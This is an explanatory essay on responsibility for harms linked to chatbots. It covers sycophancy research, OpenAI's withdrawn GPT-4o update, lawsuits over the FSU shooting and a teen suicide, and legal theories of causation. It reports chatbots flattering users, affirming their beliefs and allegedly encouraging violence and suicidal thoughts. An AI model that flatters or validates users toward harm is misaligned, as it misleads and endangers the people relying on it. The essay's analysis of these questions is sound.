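# Who is responsible when a language model's words lead to harm: the model, its makers, or the people and institutions that act on it

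## The question and the parties involved

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that runs on one. When a model's output contributes to harm, the events usually form a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer offers it to the public or uses it in its own work, a user converses with it, a person or institution then acts, and someone is harmed. Asking who is responsible means asking which of these parties caused the harm, which deserve blame, and which should pay or face punishment, and the answers may differ.

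One party often has several roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then attacks a stranger is both the user and the person who acts, and in a suicide the user is also the victim. In an army or a government office, different parties hold these roles. One company trains the model, another may build it into a larger system, an analyst types the request, and a commander who never saw the exchange gives the order.

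### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model basically predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example "Mary had a little". The model gives each possible next word a probability, with "lamb" near the top. The software picks one of the most likely words, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The same question can get different replies because the pick is partly random.

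The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next word in a passage from a book, a website or a forum, and the training software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the real word more probable. Large models have hundreds of billions of these numbers. 3Blue1Brown's mathematics series *Neural Networks* points out that no human deliberately sets any of them.

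This first stage, pre-training, yields a "base model", which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a base model into a chatbot. OpenAI first trains it on good replies written by people or existing models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model replies to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the replies, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

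A language model keeps no memory of its own between replies. It computes each reply from its fixed parameters and the text it is given, which normally includes the conversation so far and sometimes stored notes about the user (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026, *Irresponsible Counselors*). After a long conversation, the user has therefore written much of the text used to compute the next reply.

### Why the replies tend to agree with the user

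Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm what they already believe. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. One of the models, GPT-4o, was released in 2024, and later models may flatter more or less.

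The usual explanation for language models' flattery is that people like agreement, so training on people's ratings rewards it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with 2,405 participants, support the claim that people like agreement. Participants rated flattering replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done, and were 13% more inclined to return to the source. The experiments included no neutral replies, so they don't show whether people also prefer flattery to balanced advice.

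The second half is less secure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defends the standard account (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences) but concedes that most earlier evidence is observational and does not separate the possible causes. Two later studies looked for the origin of sycophancy directly, using open models whose makers had published copies from successive stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three such models. After supervised fine-tuning, but before preference training, the scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' tastes.

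Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families. They measured how much more probable each model made its own answer than a rival one, and how much of that lead a user's claim removed. The model switches to the rival only when the claim removes the whole lead, so a model with firm answers can look independent even when the claim moves it just as far as it moves others. On this measure, every base model deferred to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B"), and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable source's. When a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept the answer, but every version with later training dropped it more often.

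These results do not fully agree. Yang and colleagues' base models gave up correct answers under pushback 59 to 78% of the time, more often than the same models did after fine-tuning. Differences between the tests may explain this. Yang and colleagues used escalating arguments and had a second model grade free-text answers, while Yao and colleagues objected without giving an argument and used single-letter answers. Both groups also worked with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the big commercial chatbots. Still, the results establish that flattery has more than one source, and that "users asked for it" is at best a partial explanation. Even "the developer" can mean two organisations, since Tülu 3, a model used in both studies, starts from a base model that Meta trained.

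### What a developer can change or watch after release

A company that runs its model on its own computers keeps considerable control over it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by its own account, flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because trial users liked the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday staff had seen the problem, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly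 was "ultimately our responsibility".

The company can also monitor conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag possible threats, trained staff who review the flagged accounts, bans for users who break the rules, and reports to the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" to others. OpenAI published this two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia, whose perpetrator had lost a ChatGPT account months earlier. OpenAI is describing its own procedures, and it gives no figures on how many dangerous cases they miss.

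Little of this holds for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that nobody can contain such a model after release and that others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds misuse of these models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The developer still chose how to train the model and whether to release it, but day-to-day control passes to whoever runs the copy, which may be the user alone on a private machine.

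### Cause, blame and liability

Causal responsibility means having helped bring about an outcome, and moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a young child can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent whom others can fairly blame. Liability means that the law can make someone pay or punish them, and it can exist without moral fault.

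One person can cause a harm, another can deserve the blame, and a third party can be legally required to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. Suppose that the button is the light switch, and that a rare manufacturing defect makes the treadmill start when the lights come on. Suppose also that a colleague noticed this the day before and told nobody. John caused the fall, but few people would blame him, because he had no way of knowing that the switch would start the treadmill. The colleague deserves the blame despite having touched nothing. The manufacturer may have to pay Mary even if it took every reasonable care, because many legal systems hold manufacturers liable for defective goods without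 proof of fault.

Someone can also deserve blame without being legally liable, and free-speech law is one reason. In *When The AI Says To Kill*, the journalist Jess McHugh discusses a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. The mother alleges that a chatbot encouraged the suicidal thoughts of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide. The company raised a free-speech defence, and the constitutional scholar Eugene Volokh supported it with a brief arguing that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as to share it. If he is right, that limits what a court can hold the company liable for, even if its conduct was blameworthy. The judge did not accept the defence at that early stage, and Character.AI later agreed to settle several such suits.

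Philosophers usually require control and knowledge for moral blame. A person has control if they acted freely, which on one view requires a real ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt rejected this view in 1969, arguing that a man who does wrong for his own reasons seems responsible even if, unknown to him, somebody stood ready to make him do it anyway. People who act on desires that come from indoctrination or mental illness are hard cases on any view, because they may do exactly what they choose and still be doubtful targets of blame. Some chatbot users fall into this group. Developers raise a different problem about control, since they don't set the model's individual parameters but do choose the data, the rewards and when to release the model.

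The knowledge condition requires a person to be aware of what they are doing, what makes it wrong, its likely consequences and, some add, an alternative. Ignorance excuses, unless the ignorance is itself blameworthy. If John had walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill", his mistake would no longer excuse him. Michael Zimmerman and others hold a stricter view, that John is to blame for not knowing only if he earlier did something he was aware was wrong, such as throwing away the instructions. Critics reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though they did not think of the allergy at the time. This dispute affects whether a company is to blame for failing to run a test it did not think of.

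Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have foreseen a broken arm, others that it is enough to have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. The same disagreement arises in the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A question about knowledge comes before the legal one: whether a company must foresee this particular attack or only that some users will plan attacks.

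### Five answers

Many people blame the person who acted. OpenAI has taken a similar position in court, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Another answer is that responsibility lies with the institution that relied on the output. This applies where the institution had its own duty to check before acting, as an army does before a strike such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran.

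Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Adam Raine's parents, blames OpenAI. Raine died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and Edelson told McHugh that the chatbot pushed people into acts they would not otherwise have committed. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he misused the product. Florida's attorney general also holds companies responsible and wants those whose chatbots take part in crimes to pay heavy fines and compensate victims, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports.

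No one in these disputes seems to argue that the model itself is responsible. Adam Kunz, a scholar of cults and coercion, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which he thinks AI cannot currently have.

The last answer is that nobody is to blame. Its best-known source is the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that when a machine learns its behaviour and its makers cannot predict it, it becomes increasingly difficult to hold any designer or operator fully responsible. Such a case is called a responsibility gap. All the answers except this one can be combined.

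### Advice compared with direct action

Matthias's argument fits machines that act on the world themselves. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, investigators can trace the events from the sensors to the steering, and the remaining dispute is among the people who built, sold and supervised the car. A chatbot, by contrast, affects the world only when somebody acts on its words. That person has their own reasons and could have ignored the words, so an investigator has to estimate how much the words influenced someone who may already have been inclined to act that way. Lawyers must also decide whether the words were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning that the two are connected closely enough for the law to hold whoever supplied the words responsible.

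The user also partly shapes the model's words. When someone returns night after night to the same grievance with a system that tends to agree, the transcript will not show clearly whether the user or the model led the conversation. The danger of a reply also depends on how it is used. People ask about violence for historical, fictional or preventive reasons, as OpenAI observes, and a paragraph that helps a novelist may also help an attacker.

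The research that Bertina and Shakeri review gives reasons to doubt that the person acting on a model's output is a reliable check on it. In one word-association experiment, participants relied on an algorithm's suggestions so much that their results suffered, and putting a human in the loop did not necessarily prevent this. People who take advice often cannot observe its quality, so they judge it by fluent language and a confident tone, both of which chatbots readily produce. Bertina and Shakeri argue that users feel they are talking to a counsellor when no one can answer for the advice, and that it becomes unclear how responsibility is divided among designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves. Their account is strongest for the lonely or distressed user they have in mind. A trained officer with a staff and a duty to verify is in a very different position from a 14-year-old,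 though both decide whether to act on a model's output.

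## Whether the harm would have happened without the model

A model's output can be a proximate cause of a death only if it was a cause at all, a requirement lawyers call cause in fact. They usually test for it by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the conduct in question. If an uninsured driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light passes the test because the crash would not have happened had the driver stopped. The lack of insurance fails the test, since the crash would have happened anyway.

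The but-for test is easy to pass. The cyclist's decision to ride to work that day also counts as a but-for cause, so a but-for cause need not be the main cause or a blameworthy one.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose two people independently light fires, each big enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge before they reach it. The house would still have burned if either fire had been absent, so neither passes the but-for test, which leads to the absurd result that nobody burned the house down. The Supreme Court of Minnesota faced a similar case in 1920, when a fire from a railway engine had joined another fire. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

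American courts developed this idea into the substantial factor test. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise US common law, listed what to consider: how many other factors contributed and how strongly, how much time passed, and whether the conduct set off a force that stayed active until the harm or only created a situation that was harmless until someone else acted. A chatbot's reply looks more like a situation of the second kind, which counts against calling it substantial. The Institute later dropped the phrase because it had confused courts, and returned to the but-for test with a separate rule for cases where two causes were each enough to produce the harm. Florida's standard jury instructions combine the two tests by requiring that negligence contribute substantially to a loss, so that one can reasonably say the loss would not have occurred but for it.

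The same problem could arise if a man spent months both on a violent internet forum and talking to a chatbot that agreed with him, and either alone would have been enough to move him to attack. Under a strict but-for test, neither the forum nor the chatbot company would be liable.

An act can cause a harm even when a backup cause would have produced the same harm. If one gunman shoots a man dead a second before another would have, the first gunman plainly caused the death. So a chatbot company cannot fully defend itself by showing that an attacker would have found the same information elsewhere. If the attacker used the chatbot's answer, the answer was part of how the attack came about, even if the attack would have happened without it.

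### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University's student union in Tallahassee killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a vendor from South Carolina, and wounded six other people. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university. PBS reported in May 2026 that Ikner had pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and that prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty.

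Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on place, timing and weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. She describes hundreds of conversations over several months, many of them ordinary ones about homework, exercise and dating. In others, Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied, or discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings. She alleges that on the day of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university and what would happen to the gunman.

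Joshi alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave Ikner information he used in his planning, including when the student union was busiest. She also alleges that it flattered him, fed his delusions and helped convince him that violence can be necessary to bring about change, and that OpenAI should have built a system that detected the pattern and alerted a person. Her evidence is uneven. The replies she quotes are informational, but she describes the encouragement in her own words and quotes no message urging him to attack. By her own account, ChatGPT also advised him to see a therapist.

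Two survivors have brought similar suits. Madison Askins alleges in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that ChatGPT actively assisted and encouraged the shooting. Reese Gourley sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

Florida's own suit, filed on 1 June 2026, is much broader. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages" because OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT and released it carelessly. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Besides the shooting, the suit covers dangerous medical advice and instructions to children considering suicide, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy organisation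 EPIC. The suit has ten counts, on grounds including negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

These grounds differ in how much causation Florida must prove. It can show that OpenAI's marketing deceived consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, but to win on negligence, it must prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused harm. If Florida won on deceptive marketing, Joshi's causal question would therefore remain open.

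OpenAI denies wrongdoing and has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers that people can find across public sources and did not encourage anything illegal or harmful, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). In court, however, its September 2026 motion to dismiss one of the private suits rests partly on the arguments about foresight and the duty to warn that Law360 reported. OpenAI could win on those arguments even if ChatGPT did make a difference to what happened. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October Joshi disputed a further defence, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

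No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT was a cause of the shooting. In the latest reported ruling, a federal judge in Fort Pierce returned the state's suit to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Later that month, the attorney general filed a new request in the case to stop OpenAI's development work, according to *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (WFSU, 2026).

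The nearest precedent is the suit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss several of the mother's claims, including negligence and strict liability, according to the National Law Review. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be enough to support the claims. The ruling means that a plaintiff can plausibly allege that a chatbot caused a death, but the court did not decide whether the chatbot caused this one.

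### Choosing the comparison

"Without the model" can mean a world with no chatbots, a world in which Ikner used a search engine, or a world in which ChatGPT refused to answer. The but-for test can give a different result for each.

A court deciding a negligence case compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. If a driver hits a cyclist, the court asks whether careful driving would have prevented the injury, not whether the cyclist would have been unhurt in a world without cars. For Joshi, then, the relevant alternative is a ChatGPT that refused, challenged the user or called in a human reviewer. A legislature considering whether to allow chatbots at all should instead make the comparison with a world without them, and it would have to count any attacks that chatbots prevent as well as those they contribute to.

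OpenAI's reply about public sources relies on the comparison with a search engine, which works well for the information ChatGPT gave. A student can see when the student union fills up, and newspapers have covered past school shootings at length. If ChatGPT only supplied such facts, it probably made little difference to whether the attack took place.

But as well as finding facts, a chatbot answers the user's exact question, handles follow-up questions and may draw on months of earlier conversation. This saves effort, which could matter if a small obstacle would have made the person stop. Research on suicide prevention gives this some support, since many people who meet an obstacle at a moment of crisis do not look for another method. It is less clear that this applies to someone who has planned an attack for weeks. The comparison with search engines also does little to help judge the claim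 that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, because a search engine doesn't tell a lonely user that it understands him. That claim depends on how much a chatbot can influence people, which experiments on persuasion try to measure.

A chatbot that refused might have stopped him, or he might have reworded the question or opened another website. Losing a ChatGPT account did not stop the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so taking the chatbot away is not always enough. An alert might do more, but only if several things go right. Suppose, for illustration, that the software flags half of the dangerous conversations, reviewers report half of those to the police, and the police prevent half of the reported attacks. The chance of preventing the attack is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, far below the "more likely than not" that a civil plaintiff normally has to prove. Repeated warning signs would raise the figure, and Joshi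 alleges that there were many.

The result also depends on which harm the test is about. Joshi is suing over her husband's death, so she needs to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT's answer, not that there would have been no shooting. If the answer led the gunman to choose one hour over another, then without it Chabba might have survived an attack that killed somebody else. This makes cause in fact easier to prove but proximate cause harder to argue, because who was in the building can seem a matter of luck.

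### Uplift

The companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, have their own version of the but-for test. They use "uplift" to mean the ability a model gives someone who wants to do harm, beyond what that person could achieve with other available tools.

One way to measure a model's contribution is a randomised trial. Researchers give volunteers a task that stands in for part of a dangerous project. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Experts score the results without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the uplift. Because random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, the internet-only group shows roughly how the other group would have done without the model, but a court trying a single case has no such group for comparison.

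Uplift is a poor measure of the model's possible effect in the Florida case. Laboratories worry most about weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, where lack of skill is a main obstacle. Shootings require much less expertise, so a model can provide almost no uplift for a shooting and still affect whether someone decides to commit one. The trials would miss that effect because they measure only what people are able to do. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people.

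Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If the comparison group can use rival chatbots, any single company's model may add nothing, because another would have given the same answer. Every company could then truthfully claim zero uplift even though the chatbots together made a real difference. This is the backup gunman problem again, with rival models as the backup. A baseline without any chatbot avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of the technology and cannot isolate one company's contribution.

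### Base rates and the count of linked deaths

Researchers cannot ethically run trials of this kind to test whether chatbots lead people to kill, so those who suspect this often cite the number of known cases. One database lists 19 deaths linked to chatbots from January 2025 to July 2026, but that count alone is very weak evidence about causation.

The difficulty is the base rate, or how common chatbot use is in general. If 40% of young men in a country use a chatbot every week, then about 40 of every 100 attackers from that group will have used one in the week before their attack, even if chatbots have no effect. Investigators will find the conversations on the attackers' phones, as they would find text messages and web searches.

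The numbers are larger for suicide. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, about one person in eight. If those users had the average risk, nearly 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year. Most of these deaths never enter a database. The exceptions are cases where a family found the logs, or a lawyer or reporter took an interest.

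So the count could be too high, because some of the 19 people might have died anyway, or too low, because chatbots may have played a part in many other deaths where nobody checked. A better study would compare rates of violence among people who use chatbots in a particular way and otherwise similar people who don't. But public mass shootings are so rare that even a large study might find too few to compare.

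### From relative risk to a single case

If such a study existed, it would produce a relative risk, or RR: the risk among people with the exposure divided by the risk among similar people without it. Epidemiologists and courts use this number to estimate the probability that the exposure caused a particular case, mostly in disputes over drugs and chemicals. The formula is

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

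To see where the formula comes from, imagine ten million people who don't use chatbots, 20 of whom each commit an attack, and ten million similar people who use chatbots. If the relative risk is 1.5, the chatbot users commit 30 attacks, 10 more than the other group. If we know nothing else about a given attack among those 30, the probability that a chatbot caused it is 10/30, or one third, which matches the formula's (1.5 − 1)/1.5. If the relative risk is 2, the chatbot users commit 40 attacks, 20 of them extra, and the probability is (2 − 1)/2, or one half.

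A civil plaintiff must usually show that causation is more likely than not, so some American courts have looked for a relative risk above 2. If the relative risk were 1.5, chatbots would cause a third of the attacks in the group, but no victim could win on statistics alone. If it were 2.1, every victim could win, even though nearly half of the attacks would have happened anyway.

The formula assumes that the exposure itself causes the difference in risk. With chatbots, there are reasons to doubt this. Lonely and distressed people may talk to chatbots more, and some of them may already be at higher risk of violence. Causation can also be reversed, because someone who has already decided on an attack is likely to ask questions about attacks. A study of users who discuss mass shootings with a chatbot could therefore find a very high relative risk even if the chatbot had never influenced anyone.

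The formula also assumes that the exposure only adds cases. Suppose that ten people in a group would have become attackers without chatbots, and that chatbots dissuade four of them and lead four others to attack. There are still ten attackers, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although chatbots caused four of the ten attacks. Timing causes a similar problem. If a chatbot leads a man to attack in April when he would otherwise have attacked in October, a study that counts attacks by year finds no effect, even though the chatbot may have changed who was harmed.

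Even a sound relative risk is an average for a group, and it changes with the group chosen. Ikner was a ChatGPT user, a young man, a student and, according to Joshi, someone with depression and an interest in mass shootings. Each of these groups could have a different relative risk, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Nobody appears to have measured any of them. For now, a judgement about his case has to rest on the evidence about him, much of it chat logs.

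### What a chat log can prove

A chat log is good evidence of what the user and the model wrote, and in what order. It can show who first mentioned violence, whether the model refused or gave a warning, and what a company could have seen if it had looked. It can also narrow the possible explanations for the harm. If a man described a complete plan before the model had written anything about it, the model did not give him the idea. If he wrote that he had decided against an attack, then took it up again after the model urged him on, that would be serious evidence that the model's reply mattered.

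Investigators can test part of the counterfactual. If they have the same version of the model and the same text, they could generate the reply a thousand times and count how often the model refuses. They could also change the system prompt and see whether refusals increase. This would help to show whether a safer design was available. Investigators can't rerun the user's decision, so these tests would not reveal what the user would have done after a refusal.

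A log also leaves out what the person watched, whom he spoke to elsewhere and what he already knew, so it can make the chatbot look like the only influence on him. Other evidence may correct this. A web search for the same fact an hour earlier would suggest that he didn't need the chatbot's answer, and a diary might show that he made his decision before the first conversation.

In the Florida case, Ikner may have formed the intention to attack during his conversations with ChatGPT, or he may already have had it and used ChatGPT as a reference book. His questions about earlier shootings fit both accounts equally well. According to Joshi, he uploaded photographs of guns that belonged to his stepmother, which suggests that ChatGPT did not provide the means. His question about the busiest time is evidence of planning, but he may already have decided to attack when he asked it. Ikner's testimony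 might help, though people are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and a defendant who faces the death penalty has good reason to put some of the blame on ChatGPT.

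## When a person's own decision breaks the chain of causes

Even if the evidence showed that the Florida gunman would not have attacked without ChatGPT, Joshi would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a proximate cause of her husband's death. The company could reply that the gunman made his own decision to kill. Courts accept such replies less often than one might expect, though to many people this one seems to settle the matter. Courts and philosophers argued about them long before chatbots existed.

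### Why some causes do not count

A proximate cause is a cause in fact that is also close enough to the harm, by rules of law or morality, for us to hold whoever supplied it responsible. Without this limit, a person could be responsible for everything that followed from one careless act.

In a Pennsylvania case from 1899, a tram driver was breaking the local speed limit during a storm when a tree fell on the tram. He sued the borough for leaving a dangerous tree standing, and the borough replied that he had been speeding. His speed was a but-for cause of the accident, since a slower tram would not have been under the tree when it fell, but speeding doesn't make a tree more likely to fall on a tram. The court decided for the driver because only chance had brought him there.

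Moral blame needs a similar limit. A man who carelessly gives a stranger the wrong directions deserves some blame for the time the stranger wastes. If lightning kills the stranger on the wrong road, few people would blame the man for the death, even though it would not have happened without his mistake.

In law, a proximate cause need not be the one nearest in time or space. Someone who mails a poisoned cake is a proximate cause of a death a week later and a thousand miles away. In 1991 the Supreme Court of California rejected a standard jury instruction on proximate cause, partly because jurors tended to think the phrase meant the nearest cause. So a conversation isn't ruled out as a proximate cause of a killing just because the killer acted after it.

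### Hart and Honoré's principle

Lawyers call a later act by someone else an intervening act, or a superseding one if it relieves the first party of responsibility. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of when this happens in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that we normally stop tracing a harm back through its causes when we reach a free, informed and deliberate human act intended to bring the harm about.

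In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when a second man, acting on his own, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. They hold that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the first man would have caused it.

If any of these conditions is missing, the first man may still be a cause of the forest fire. The second man is not fully free if he acts under a threat, he is not informed if he thinks the can contains water, and he does not act deliberately if he spills the petrol by accident. A Kentucky court made a similar distinction in 1910, after petrol leaked from a derailed railway tank car and a man struck a match nearby. The court held that the railway could be liable for the explosion if the man had been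 careless, but not if he had lit the petrol out of malice.

The principle has moral appeal because it treats adults as responsible for what they do. It also protects speech. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1972 that a government may not restrict speech merely because it persuades people that a harmful act is worth doing, since the listener judges the reasons and decides whether to act on them. Scanlon later came to think this was too strict, but holding writers responsible for everything their readers freely did would still make it risky to publish a history of terrorism.

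Hart and Honoré accepted that people other than the last person to act freely can be responsible. They treated giving someone a reason to act, through persuasion, threats or bribes, as a separate kind of connection that can justify liability. They also accepted that someone can be liable for carelessly giving a wrongdoer an opportunity, if the reason for taking care was to prevent that kind of wrong.

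### The foreseeable-risk test

The American Law Institute now favours a different test, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. It gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. Doing so is careless because the child might shoot someone, so the hunter is liable if she does. He is not liable if she drops the gun and breaks her toe, because the gun's weight was not what made it wrong to hand it to her.

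Under this test, a free choice has no special power to break the chain. The chain holds if the possibility of such a choice was one of the risks. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house left it unlocked for two hours while he went to get wallpaper, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and knew what he was doing, but the court still held the decorator liable, because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out.

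Courts usually require a defendant to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not the particular person or day. A company with a billion users could have no reason to suspect a particular user and still have good reason to expect that some user will commit a serious attack. Suppose that one user in 50 million does so in a given year after discussing it with a chatbot. Among a billion users, there would be about 20 attacks a year on average. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a year without any is about e⁻²⁰, or one in 500 million.

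The result also depends on how people describe the risk. OpenAI could describe the danger of a flattering chatbot narrowly, as bad decisions and broken friendships, while a victim's family could describe it as strengthening whatever a disturbed user already wants to do, including murder. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew mentions anger and impulsive actions, which gives the family's description some support. But the company released that update after the Florida shooting, so the account is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen beforehand.

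If a court finds that a company was careless because it failed to guard against violent users, proximate cause is fairly easy to prove under this test. Most of the dispute is then about whether the company was careless. A company is not negligent just because somebody uses its product to do harm.

### The argument that a chatbot cannot be the proximate cause

The defence based on the killer's choice has two premises and a conclusion:

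1. A voluntary, informed act by another person breaks the causal chain.
2. The killer's act was voluntary and informed.
3. So the chain ends with the killer, and nothing a chatbot wrote earlier was a proximate cause of the killing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. The argument isn't specific to chatbots. If it works, it also shows that a friend who spent months urging the killer on was not a proximate cause. Someone who accepts this can still blame the friend for complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. It is harder to accuse a company of complicity if nobody there ever saw the conversation.

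### Whether a free act always breaks the chain

Premise 1 is too broad as a statement of law, as the case of the decorator shows. The American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement has a similar exception, under which even a deliberate crime does not relieve a careless party of liability if the likelihood of such a crime was one of the hazards that made their conduct careless.

The Supreme Court of California has applied similar reasoning to words. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him killed another motorist by forcing him off the road. In 1975 the court upheld a verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable result of the contest, and it rejected a free-speech defence. The case gives only limited help to someone like Joshi because the station had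 urged its listeners to hurry, and the teenagers were reckless but did not mean to kill anyone.

Courts are still more cautious about holding others responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, and their decisions often depend on whether there were specific warning signs. A company that has closed a user's account, as OpenAI had before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, has more reason to foresee an attack by that user than a company that knows only that some of its users are dangerous.

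Several philosophers also reject premise 1 as a claim about moral responsibility. Joel Feinberg argued in *Doing and Deserving* (1970) that people can cause one another's voluntary acts. For example, a woman who insults a man she knows has a short temper may cause him to shout at her, although nothing forces him to. On Feinberg's view, the more predictable the second person's response, the less it weakens the causal link between the first person's act and the result.

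In *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman denied that another person's free act in itself reduces anyone's moral responsibility. Suppose two people each want a rival's house to burn down. One sets a timer that will start a fire. The other tells a violent man where the rival lives, expecting him to start one. If both are equally sure of the outcome, it is hard to see why the second person should be less to blame. The violent man is also to blame, but that does not excuse the person who told him where to go.

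Michael Moore questions whether human choices can break causal chains at all. In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), he treats a free choice as an event with causes of its own. He also thinks causation comes in degrees and tends to weaken as a chain gets longer. If he is right, a killer's decision might leave a chatbot with only a small causal contribution to the death, but would not reduce that contribution to zero just because it was free.

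These arguments make premise 1 hard to defend as a general moral principle, but they don't show that a chatbot company is to blame for a killing. The example of the two arsonists depends on both wanting the fire. A company that answers questions from a billion people does not want any of them to kill, so its blame must depend on whether it neglected a risk it should have reduced. Feinberg's point about predictability may help the company, since very few users respond to flattery with violence. Hart and Honoré's principle could be useful as a legal rule even if Moore is right about causation, because people need to know roughly what others can sue them for.

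### Whether the act was voluntary and informed

Premise 2 is usually true of an adult who plans a shooting for weeks, understanding that he will kill people and intending to. This holds even if he has false beliefs about politics or about how the country will react. Other users are less clearly in control of their actions or aware of what they are doing.

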